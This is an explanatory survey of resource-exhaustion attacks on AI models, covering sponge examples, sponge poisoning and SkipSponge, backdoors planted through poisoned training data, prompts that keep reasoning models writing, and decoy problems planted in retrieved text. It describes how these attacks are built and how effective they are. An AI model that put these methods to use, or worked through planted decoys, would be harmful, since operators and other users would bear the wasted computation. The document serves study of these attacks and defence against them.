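# Resource exhaustion attacks trained into AI models

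## What a model spends when it answers, and how an attacker can raise it

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer system use more computation, energy, time or money than its task needs. Such an attack on an AI model can leave the answers correct and increase only the resources used to produce them. An attacker can do this with a specially built input, or can change the model itself by corrupting its training data or altering its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does.

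The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes resource exhaustion attacks as attacks on availability, meaning that they disrupt timely and reliable access to a system. Most research on attacking AI models is about making them give wrong answers. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares resource exhaustion attacks with older forms of denial of service. The older attacks usually flood a server with traffic, and operators respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. A request that makes the model do extra computation can be of ordinary size and arrive alone, so it often gets past these limits.

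### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. It answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in memory. In the second, called decoding, it generates one token per step, adding each to the text before generating the next. Every step requires reading the model's weights and the stored results from memory. Decoding ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit the operator has set. The number of steps therefore depends on what the model writes, so an attacker who can influence its output can influence the resources it uses.

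The energy a model uses to answer depends mostly on the length of the answer. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the energy a single A100 graphics processor used above its idle level. When they fixed the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, the total stayed within 2% of 440 joules. Lengthening the answer with the prompt fixed raised energy use almost perfectly linearly, by about 1.72 joules per extra output token. By that linear fit, a 300-token answer uses about 510 joules and a 3,000-token answer about 5,150.

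*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) compared the energy used by input and output tokens in two small models running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. An output token took about 850 times as much energy as an input token when the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much when it was 112,000. At the lower ratio, reading a 112,000-token prompt takes about as much energy as writing 150 tokens. The tests ran one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many together and spreads the energy used to fetch the model's weights across them, which should narrow the gap. With less optimised software, the ratio was only about 150 to 230, because reading the prompt took much more energy.

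*Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of models doing programming work, reports that writing the answer used most of the energy except when the prompt was far longer than the answer, as with prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and answers of at most 10. Long prompts also raised the average energy per token, in one model from 5.22 to 8.59 joules. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that prompt reading deserves more attention as systems take in longer inputs. This happens in agent loops, where a model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides on its next step.

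Reasoning models lengthen the writing phase by producing a reasoning trace, a stretch of intermediate text, before the answer. Each token of the trace takes a full step, whether or not the user sees it.

### Skipping zeros

An attacker can also raise the energy use of a model that writes no text, such as an image classifier, because on some hardware that energy varies from one picture to the next. Each unit in a neural network passes on a number, its activation, which the next layer multiplies by weights. Many activations are exactly zero, a property called activation sparsity, largely because a common component called a ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the result, so some specialised chips save energy by detecting the zeros and skipping the multiplication. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022)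 cites an early study in which 44% of operations, on average, involved zeros, and in which a chip design that skipped them halved energy use. An attacker who makes more activations non-zero reduces that saving. At worst, the chip uses as much energy as it would if it did every multiplication. The effect also depends on the hardware. Gu and colleagues point out that the standard software for ordinary graphics processors generally does not skip scattered zeros, which leaves an attacker little saving to remove.

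### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text gives it general abilities, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples adapts it to a task or style of answering. Poisoning means corrupting the data or the procedure at either stage. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters.

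A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, such as a phrase in a prompt or a small pattern in an image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, and a buyer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test.

Planting a backdoor may take little data. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the text. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour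 than answering correctly while using more computation than necessary. Anthropic leaves open whether the result holds for more complex behaviours or for larger models.

### Who could plant the behaviour

A data contributor has the least access. This attacker can add or change some training examples but cannot touch the weights, the training procedure or the machines that later run the model. The examples may reach a victim through a public dataset. Some large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later users download from it. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a contributor who uploads examples to a commercial fine-tuning service, which trains the model without giving the customer its weights. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues,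 2025) also limits the attacker to part of the fine-tuning data. Its attacker is either someone who poisons a public dataset or an insider at a fine-tuning company. The limit looks too strict for an insider, who could probably change much more than the data.

An outsourced fine-tuner controls the data, the procedure and the weights until delivery. In the arrangement Cinà and colleagues describe, the customer provides training data and a minimum accuracy, and may also describe the model wanted. The customer then receives a trained model and tests it on examples the contractor has not seen. If the customer also sets a maximum for energy use, the attacker can aim to stay just under it. In the scenario in *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the contractor's access ends at delivery, and the attack works without later access to the customer's servers or the users' requests.

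A publisher of downloadable weights has the same control over the model but no particular customer. Gao and colleagues describe a publisher who releases a poisoned model on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it, and the victims then run it on their own machines. Many people fine-tune a downloaded model before using it, but this may not remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by later users, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

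Gu and colleagues also include attackers who bypass training and tamper directly with a model's stored weights, for instance by flipping individual bits in memory.

### Costly inputs, triggered backdoors and always-on changes

The following cases could use the same amount of electricity, but they differ in what the attacker has to do and in whose requests use more of it.

Some inputs make a model use extra resources even though nobody has tampered with it. The attacker only has to get such an input to the model, by sending a request or by planting text in a document that the model will read. Researchers call the best-known inputs of this kind sponge examples. The extra resource use ends when the inputs stop.

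A model with a triggered backdoor uses its normal amount of resources until it receives the trigger. The attacker therefore has to act both during training and when the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model.

An always-on attack changes the model so that it uses more computing resources on ordinary requests, without a trigger. The overhead applies to every user's requests, and the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in service.

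Researchers usually report the size of an attack as an amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by those a comparable request normally uses. Gu and colleagues say the two requests should be compared using the same model, hardware and settings. They also warn that a tenfold increase in some measure of work does not necessarily make a request take ten times as long.

An attack that makes triggered requests much more expensive can still have little effect on the total bill if few requests carry the trigger. If a fraction *s* of requests carries the trigger, each of these costs *k* times the normal amount, and requests otherwise cost about the same, then the average cost is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). For example, if one request in a hundred costs ten times as much, the average rises by 9%. An always-on change that doubles the cost of each request doubles the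 bill. Wang and colleagues therefore argue in *FragToken* that always-on changes are the more serious threat to a large service.

The argument holds for total resource use, but it has two weaknesses. First, resource-heavy requests that arrive together can delay everyone else's. Whether that causes an outage depends, as Gu and colleagues stress, on spare capacity, existing limits and queues, which the factor does not measure. Second, the always-on change is in principle easier to detect. Any test that measures resource use will reveal it if the tester has a clean version of the model for comparison, whereas a backdoor uses no extra resources until someone supplies the trigger.

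### Why correct answers hide the cost

People who buy or download a model mostly want to know whether its answers are right. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who checks a model's accuracy, finds it satisfactory and puts the model into service. That check would not reveal that the model uses too much energy.

Experiments support this, though they do not all establish the same thing. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of examples that included a poisoned one. The model scored 9.4 out of 10 on a standard set of ordinary instructions, the same as after clean fine-tuning, and its answers averaged 316 tokens, compared with 321 for the clean version. Routine tests of quality and length would therefore have missed the attack. But when the attack took effect, the model repeated itself until it reached its output limit, which anyone reading the output would notice. Liu and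 colleagues aimed for a less visible backdoor, which lengthens the reasoning trace and is meant to leave the final answer unchanged, so a check on answers can pass even during an attack.

A long trace is visible to anyone who looks at it, but the attack in Wang and colleagues' *FragToken* adds generation steps without making the text longer. The same written word can correspond to one token or to several shorter ones, and a model that habitually uses the shorter ones takes more steps to produce text of normal length. Only a count of the tokens, or a measurement of the time or energy used to generate them, reveals the change.

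Gu and colleagues conclude that a monitor that tracks answer quality may miss such an attack unless it also tracks signs such as timing, repetition or truncated output. Even timing is ambiguous, because hard questions legitimately produce long answers and traffic changes from week to week, so a rise in resource use will often have an innocent explanation.

### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Surveys classify these attacks in different ways. Gu and colleagues group them by which part of the computation uses more resources. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, propose dividing them by the kind of output they produce. In overthinking, the extra text still serves the task and the model is still on course to stop, but the output is longer than it needs to be, as when a reasoning model writes a long, repetitive trace for 2 + 3. In unbounded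 drift, the task or the normal stopping process no longer governs what the model writes. The model may repeat a phrase in a loop, or several agents may keep triggering one another.

Length alone does not distinguish overthinking from looping. A model can start by overthinking and then fall into a loop, in which case Zhang and colleagues classify it by whatever mainly keeps the output going. They use the division to organise the research and do not claim that every case fits neatly into one category. They expect it to be hardest to apply to agents, where resource use may build up across tool calls, memory and messages between models. The distinction still matters to a defender, because cutting off a loop loses little useful output, while cutting off an overthinking model may lose a correct answer that was a few hundred tokens away.

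The division describes the text a model generates, so it doesn't cover some attacks. A classifier attacked so that fewer of its activations are zero generates no text. The model in *FragToken* writes an answer of ordinary length and stops where it should, but it uses more tokens than necessary to spell the words.

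## Inputs that force a normal model to do extra work

Programmers knew that some inputs make a program do extra work long before language models existed. Many common algorithms are fast on typical inputs and very slow on a few unusual ones, which an attacker who controls the input can supply. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how much damage this could do to programs that use hash tables, a standard way of storing items for quick lookup.

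A hash table stores items in numbered buckets. A hash function turns each item, such as a word, into a bucket number, and normally spreads the items so evenly that each bucket holds only a few. To add an item, the program computes its bucket number and checks for duplicates in that bucket, so adding *n* items takes roughly *n* steps. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program checks the second item against one other, the third against two, and so on, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 checks, or about four billion for 90,000 items. Items practically never all collide by chance, but an attacker who knows the hash function can work out in advance which ones will.

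Crosby and Wallach built two sets of about 90,000 short strings, each designed to collide in a different version of the programming language Perl. The older version took 6,506 seconds to load the set built against it, and the newer took 6,838, or almost two hours each. Each version loaded the other's set in under 2 seconds. Finding the strings took about an hour of computing. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24, and a stream of packets slow enough for a dial-up modem made it miss 71% of its traffic. The effect on Squid, a web cache, was much weaker, with a batch of web addresses taking 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6.

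Much of this also applies to neural networks. Two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of work, and engineers optimise for typical inputs. An attacker may need to know less about a model than about a hash table. Crosby and Wallach's attacker has to know the hash function, but someone attacking a model can try inputs and time the replies.

Their remedy, universal hashing, doesn't carry over to language models. The program picks its hash function at random when it starts, so nobody can predict which items will collide. Users lose nothing, because the table holds the same items whichever function it uses. But users often want a long answer from a language model, so a developer can't simply prevent long answers. The work also grows differently. Doubling the number of colliding items quadruples the work for a hash table, while a language model stops at its output limit, and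 a network that labels pictures of a fixed size does nearly the same work every time.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for the same gap between average and worst case in neural networks. They expected extra work to come from denser activations, which leave a chip fewer zeros to skip, and from longer input and output sequences. In their example, a rare 16-letter word takes four tokens, and a single typing error raises that to seven, so an input can take more tokens without having more characters.

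The researchers searched for sponge examples mainly with a genetic algorithm. It starts from random inputs, measures the energy or time each one takes, keeps those that take the most, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. This works without any knowledge of the model as long as the attacker can time its replies. For images, they also used the model's weights to calculate which pixel changes would raise the activations. They measured energy on an Intel server processor and a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and estimated it for a simulated chip that skips calculations with zeros.

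The results depended heavily on the task. With inputs of 15 characters, sponge examples raised the graphics card's energy use 28-fold and 31-fold in two English–German translation models, and 4.3-fold in an English–French one. A model that judged whether sentences were acceptable English used only 11% more energy at 15 characters, and about twice as much at 50. In most of these tests, time rose less than energy. It rose 24-fold and 26-fold in the two English–German models.

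Random strings also increased energy use. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, random strings of 50 characters used 13.5 times the normal energy, and sponge examples used 26.6 times. In the German translation models, random strings used only 1.4 to 1.6 times the normal energy. Almost any meaningless string breaks into many tokens, but finding inputs that made a translation model keep generating text required a search.

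Sponge examples also lost most of their effect on models other than the one used to find them. In one test, they raised a translation model's energy use on the graphics card 41-fold, but when Shumailov and colleagues gave three other translation models the sponge examples found on that one, the increase was between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold.

Sponge examples raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3%, and only on the simulated chip. There was little room for a larger increase, since in ResNet-18, one of the networks tested, ordinary photographs already left 87% of activations non-zero, against a theoretical maximum of 98%. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues write that sponge examples increase energy use dramatically by changing activations, but in the original experiments the dramatic increases occurred in text models, mainly because sequences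 became longer. Searching for sponge images may not be worthwhile in any case. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports that simpler attacks, based on how networks respond to uniform surfaces, did about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

In the best-known result, inputs of 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The 1-millisecond baseline probably inflates the factor. The researchers suspected that Azure was storing replies and returning them almost instantly for repeated inputs, and an ordinary sentence took one of the translation models about 56 milliseconds on their own graphics card. Against that baseline, 6 seconds would be a factor of about 107, though this is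 only a rough correction because the hardware and inputs differed. Nobody outside Microsoft could measure the energy used.

The search in *Sponge Examples* selected inputs for high energy use or long running time, and did not require the model's answer to stay correct. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) nevertheless describes sponge examples as inputs that preserve the model's predicted class. When a 50-character input produces a translation thousands of characters long, the translation is very unlikely to be good.

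### Delaying the end of an answer

Later work on text focused on keeping the model from ending its output. Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to two attacks on translation models, TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022), in which small changes to a sentence delayed the end-of-sequence token and pushed the output towards its maximum length.

This is effective because the attacker only has to make stopping unlikely at each of many steps, not impossible. Suppose the model's chance of generating the end-of-sequence token is at most *q* at every step, and the operator's limit is *R* tokens. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the expected length is then at least (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*R*</sup>)/*q*, which is close to 1/*q* when *R* is much larger than 1/*q*. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a 1% chance of stopping at each step gives an average of about 100 tokens,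 and a 0.01% chance gives about 8,000.

One approach is to directly lower the probability that the model ends its response. Dong, Zhang and colleagues did this with prompts they call Engorgio, presented in 2025. Gu and colleagues report that these prompts made open models write about 2 to 13 times as much as usual, typically over 90% of the permitted length. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the prompts.

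Another approach is to get the model into a repetitive pattern that it is unlikely to leave. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) found this more effective than suppressing the end-of-sequence token. The tested model's replies normally averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 was 178. With 64 tokens of optimised text in the prompt, the average rose to 6,019. Zhang and colleagues describe LoopLLM, which also produces repetitive loops. It uses a search based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

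These prompts usually ruin the answer. They are also fragile, because language models normally pick each token partly at random, and one unexpected token can return the model to an ordinary reply. Miao and colleagues tried to avoid this by optimising only for how the answer begins. Their attacker searches for a 20-token prefix to the question that makes a reasoning model open its answer with doubt and keep returning to that doubt. The model then lengthens its own reasoning without having to follow any particular wording. On primary-school maths problems, this raised the average output of a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. Accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, and on a harder set of problems from 93% to 16%, mostly because the model hit its output limit before giving an answer.

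### Decoy problems in retrieved text

*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack meant to make a reasoning model do extra work without changing its answer. Many applications give such a model text from web pages or other sources that the operator does not control. The attacker plants a decoy problem in this text that takes a lot of reasoning but is unrelated to the user's question. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning trace and then answers the user as expected, while someone other than the attacker pays for the extra reasoning.

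Reasoning tokens rose by up to 27 times on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, by up to 46 times on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, and by up to 12 times on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. They rose by up to 12.7 times in first tests on coding agents and by up to 2.7 times in tests with images. These are the highest figures, and the attack does not always work. *POT* (2025) shows a case in which OpenAI's o1 ignored the decoy and solved the maths problem it had been given.

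The attacker also has to get the model to read the planted text. *CODE* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for not connecting what a system retrieves with how the model then reasons, and proposes planting contradictory material in the collection the system searches. Gu and colleagues describe a similar attack, RA-ICA, which raised token use by up to 13.1 times and succeeded in over 90% of cases with the answers intact. They add that in practice the attack depends on whether the system takes in the attacker's document, ranks it highly enough to retrieve it, and trusts its source.

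### Attacking a model through its public interface

Commercial providers do not usually let customers see a model's weights or next-token probabilities, so methods such as Engorgio do not work on their models directly. In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) objected that research had concentrated on attackers with full access. Their method, AutoDoS, needs only the ability to send requests. It automatically builds a tree of related queries and expands it so that the model has more to cover in its answer.

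*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that draw long answers, using only the length of each reply to decide what to try next. To reduce the number of attempts, it searches over a small set of numbers that it converts into text, rather than over every possible combination of words. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 20-token prompts on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and limited each search to between 10,000 and 100,000 generated tokens. ThinkTrap drew longer answers than four rival methods on every model except Llama 3.2, where the sponge search did better when the token limit was very small.

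ThinkTrap's title refers to "infinite thinking", but the researchers cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens. That is not an extraordinary length for a reasoning model. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the open model QwQ-32b averaged 3,956 tokens on ordinary multiple-choice maths questions with no attack. ThinkTrap shows that an inexpensive search can push many models to a modest limit, but not how much longer their answers would have been without the cutoff.

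More recent results are available for a larger model. Miao and colleagues ran a version of Chatter Attack that does not need the weights against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters:

| Task | Normal output, tokens | Under attack, tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, primary-school maths | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| GDPval, professional work | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
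| Terminal Bench 2.0, work at a command line | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |

The attack produced its largest amplification factor on the task where it added the least text. It added about 2,600 tokens to an easy maths problem and about 9,300 to a command-line task. Amplification factors from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing the length of a normal response, and the largest ones tend to come from questions that a model usually answers briefly.

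Prefixes found on one model were less effective on another, as was the case with sponge examples. Prefixes from a small open model roughly doubled the output of OpenAI's o3 on the easy maths problems, from 363 tokens to 798. DeepSeek-R1's output rose by only a quarter.

### Whether the attacker needs an optimised prompt

In 2024, just asking for a very long answer was not a good substitute for this optimisation. Gao and colleagues gave seven models 125 plain instructions to repeat, count or write at length, some asking for as many as 16,000 items or words. The answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens, because most models refused or stopped early.

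Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *NaturalSloth*. They started with human-written examples of harmless-looking instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks, then used several AI agents to produce more. These instructions consistently caused excessive output in a wide range of open and commercial models, and worked even better when combined with jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safety training. The tasks differed from those of 2024, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The models had also changed, and a model that can work through long tasks can also spend a long time on pointless ones. Li and colleagues failed to attack several older models, such as Llama 2, and attributed this to the models' inability to write long answers.

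*Chatter Attack* has the best direct comparison, because it includes a list of ordinary, unoptimised instructions that tell the model to be exhaustive. The figures below are average output lengths in tokens on the primary-school maths problems.

| Input | DeepSeek-R1 derivative, 7 billion parameters | QwQ-32b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 424 | 991 | 253 |
| Repetition prompt from *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* | 1,159 | 829 | 364 |
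| Engorgio prompt of Dong and colleagues | 569 | 1,450 | 850 |
| Best of four *OverThink* variants | 851 | 2,314 | 859 |
| Plain instructions to be exhaustive | 884 | 2,634 | 1,055 |
| Chatter Attack without the weights | 7,847 | 3,150 | 1,183 |
| Chatter Attack with the weights | 13,346 | 3,298 | 1,980 |

Plain instructions did better than Engorgio and every OverThink variant on all three models. On QwQ-32b, they came close to both versions of Chatter Attack, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The 31.5-fold increase in the paper's abstract comes from the smallest model. The same method produced 3.3-fold and 7.8-fold increases on the other two.

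The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, on models those methods were not designed for, and plain instructions were less reliable on other questions. On the multiple-choice maths set, plain instructions did not lengthen QwQ-32b's answers at all, while the optimised prefix raised them from 3,956 tokens to 6,915. Still, an attacker who only wants two to four times the normal output can often get it by asking. Optimisation is worth the effort for larger increases on particular models, or where a strange request for length would attract attention, although a prefix of jumbled text is also conspicuous.

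### What happens to other users

Published measurements of how these attacks affect a whole service seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues sent a test service on 16 Ascend processors only five attack requests a minute. Response times rose by up to 100 times, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and in some cases the service failed completely. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long-output attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving systems because of optimisations in the serving software. Such software can add new requests to a batch while older ones are still running, so a short request need not wait for a long one to finish.

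The figures in *Chatter Attack* help explain the difference. Miao and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model on one A800 graphics processor, using vLLM, at about 20 requests a minute. When a tenth of the requests were attacks, the number in progress at any moment rose from 2.2 to 17.4. But the average wait for the first token rose only from 22 milliseconds to 40, which nobody would notice, and output speed fell by about a quarter, from 79 tokens a second to 60. The memory for stored intermediate results was still more than 80% empty. With more attack traffic, the memory filled up and the server became badly congested.

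These requests therefore overload a server only if it is nearly full; otherwise they just raise the operator's costs. It is harder to explain why five requests a minute crippled 16 processors. If the 4,096-token limit also applied in that test, the attack added only about 340 tokens a second, which a well-configured system of that size should handle. The way the researchers set up the service probably had a lot to do with the collapse.

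### Why the attacker has to keep sending the input

Answering a request does not change a model's weights, so the extra work ends with the reply. To cause more, the attacker has to get the input to the model again.

On a paid service, the attacker has to buy the wasted tokens. At the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $10 per million output tokens, a 4,096-token answer costs about four cents, and the largest search in their comparison costs about a dollar. That is cheap, but the provider is paid for the work, so the attack harms its capacity more than its income. Li and colleagues point out that some open models are available through free services, where the attacker pays nothing. Sending the input again also gives the operator another chance to recognise and block it. A service that stores its replies may return the old one with almost no computation, as Azure seems to have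 done.

An attacker can reduce the effort involved, but the model must still receive a special input each time. With a universal sponge, like the one tested in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, the attacker doesn't have to search for a new sponge for every input. Planting a document in a searchable collection saves more effort, because other people's questions make the system retrieve it repeatedly. Only the requests that retrieve the document require extra work, though, and deleting it ends the attack. The sponge poisoning of Cinà and colleagues, by contrast, is always on and needs no special input.

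## Training a network to use more energy per input

Sponge poisoning changes a network's training objective so that the network uses more energy on every input. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2022, kept the usual goal of making few mistakes and added a second goal of having as many non-zero activations as possible. The trained network classifies images about as well as a clean one, but its activations contain few zeros, so chips that save energy by skipping zeros save less.

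### Adding energy to the training goal

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the answers are wrong. Sponge poisoning minimises a different total:

Σ<sub>*D*</sub> *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − *λ* Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *E*(*x*, *w*)

Here *w* is the network's weights, *D* is the whole training set, and *L* is the usual loss on a picture *x* with the correct label *y*. *P* is the part of the training set the attacker can act on, and *E* is an estimate of the energy the network uses on a picture. Because of the minus sign, higher energy use reduces the total, so training favours it. The coefficient *λ* sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for extra energy use. When *λ* is zero, this is ordinary training. As *λ* rises, the network uses more energy and eventually becomes less accurate.

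Ideally, *E* would count the non-zero activations in every layer. But training makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction improves the total, and a plain count gives no direction because it is constant except where it jumps. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, in which an activation of size *a* adds *a*²/(*a*² + *σ*) for a small positive number *σ*. A zero adds nothing, an activation whose square is nine times *σ* adds 0.9, and no activation can add more than 1. Making a zero slightly positive therefore raises *E* a lot, while making a large activation larger raises it very little. If *σ* is too large, small activations add too little to the estimate, and if it is too small, the estimate behaves like the plain count again.

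In an invented example, a layer of ten units has activations of 0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4 for some picture. If the next layer has five units, the network multiplies each activation by five weights, which makes 50 multiplications. A zero-skipping chip does only the 20 that involve the four non-zero activations. If sponge poisoning raises five of the six zeros to 0.05, the chip has to do 45 multiplications, 2.25 times as many, although the new activations are so small that they barely change the next layer's results. A chip that never skips zeros does 50 in both cases.

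The same layer shows why Cinà and colleagues rejected the energy estimate that Shumailov and colleagues had used for sponge examples. That estimate depends on the squares of the activations, so it reflects how large they are rather than how many are nonzero. In the invented layer, the squares add up to 6.5. Raising five zeros to 0.05 adds only 0.0125 to this sum, while doubling the largest activation, from 2.1 to 4.2, adds 13.2 but causes no extra multiplications. Training on this estimate mostly makes active units more active. It also works against weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small so that a network doesn't fit its training examples too closely. When Cinà and colleagues tried it, energy use never rose by more than 1% and often fell, and one network's accuracy at classifying faces dropped from 77% to 19%.

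### Results on image classifiers

Cinà and colleagues attacked two standard image networks, ResNet18, with about 11 million weights, and VGG16, with about 138 million. They trained each on three sets of pictures: CIFAR10, which has small photographs in ten classes; GTSRB, which has German traffic signs; and CelebA, which has celebrity faces that they sorted into eight classes. They report an energy ratio, the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it, so a ratio of 1 means that skipping saves nothing. These are the results for the stronger version of the attack, with the attacker controlling 15% of the training updates:

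| Pictures and network | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Energy ratio, clean → attacked | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 23% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 30% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 26% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 35% |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 46% |
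| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 57% |

The ratio can't go above 1, so the attack can only remove an existing saving. For VGG16 on faces, skipping zeros saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it. Any attack of this kind could have increased energy use by at most 59%, so the 57% increase was close to the limit. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the limit was 34%. These attacks can't cause anything like the 30-fold increases that sponge examples caused in translation models.

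Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points at worst, and it rose on images of faces. Cinà and colleagues suggest that rewarding activity lets a network use more of its capacity while keeping its weights small. The extra activity appeared in the parts that normally produce zeros, such as ReLUs, some of which became active up to 100% of the time. Convolutions, the layers that scan a picture for patterns, almost never output exact zeros anyway.

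A customer could in principle demand a maximum energy ratio. But the clean networks in the table range from 0.63 to 0.77, and a customer who outsourced the training can't easily tell where in that range a clean model would fall.

Reducing the attacker's share of the training updates from 15% to 5% made little difference, with increases of 22% to 56%. But the attacker must control part of the training computation, and contributing data doesn't give them that control. The pictures in *P* are ordinary, and the attack works by changing what the training program does when it processes them. An outsourced trainer could do this, as could a participant in federated learning, where many parties compute updates to a shared model. Cinà and colleagues left attacks through data alone to future work.

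The accuracy results also depend on careful tuning. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) ran the published code with a 5% share and got similar energy increases on some networks, but with much larger drops in accuracy. VGG16's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 88% to 74% while its energy use rose by 26%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, its accuracy fell from 55% to 44% and its energy use rose by 39%. ResNet18 lost only one to three points on the colour pictures while using 14% to 25% more energy. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the same attack settings throughout, whereas Cinà and colleagues chose them for each network and dataset, which may explain the difference. A model that loses 14 points would probably fail the customer's accuracy check.

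### Editing a trained model

Te Lintelo and colleagues propose SkipSponge, an attack on a model that has already been trained. The attacker could be an insider, or someone who downloads a good model, alters it and uploads it again. The attack changes only biases, which are constants that a network adds to its intermediate results. Raising a bias just before a ReLU makes more of the results positive, so the ReLU outputs fewer zeros. The attacker raises biases as far as possible without exceeding a chosen loss of accuracy.

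SkipSponge requires much less access than sponge poisoning. The attacker needs the model's weights and a small sample of suitable data, and does not have to retrain the model. SkipSponge raised VGG16's energy use on CIFAR10 by 3.3% with only five images, and by 4.0% with 1% of the training set.

SkipSponge has a much smaller effect than sponge poisoning on most classifiers. In tests on colour pictures, it raised energy use by 1.4% to 6.5%, while sponge poisoning raised it by 14% to 39%. SkipSponge did better on networks that generate or reconstruct pictures, raising energy use by 4.8% to 13.1%, compared with 0.1% to 7.1% for sponge poisoning.

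te Lintelo and colleagues call SkipSponge stealthy, and in some ways it is. It shifts activations and biases less than sponge poisoning does. When they showed 47 people pictures from an image generator, 87% of the answers rated SkipSponge's pictures closer to the clean model's than sponge poisoning's were. But most of the attacked classifiers lost about five percentage points of accuracy, which was the limit the researchers had set. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99% to 94%, or roughly six times as many mistakes, on a task where customers expect a near-perfect score. When te Lintelo and colleagues allowed SkipSponge to cost ResNet18 only one point on CIFAR10, as sponge poisoning had, it added 2.1% to the energy use. Sponge poisoning had added 22.6%.

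### Backdoors in networks that can stop early

Early-exit networks save energy by running fewer layers on easy inputs. Such a network has several blocks of layers, with a small classifier after each block. If a classifier's confidence in its answer is above a threshold, the network outputs that answer and skips the remaining blocks. Skipping blocks saves computation on any hardware, so an attack that keeps the network from exiting early doesn't need a chip that skips zeros.

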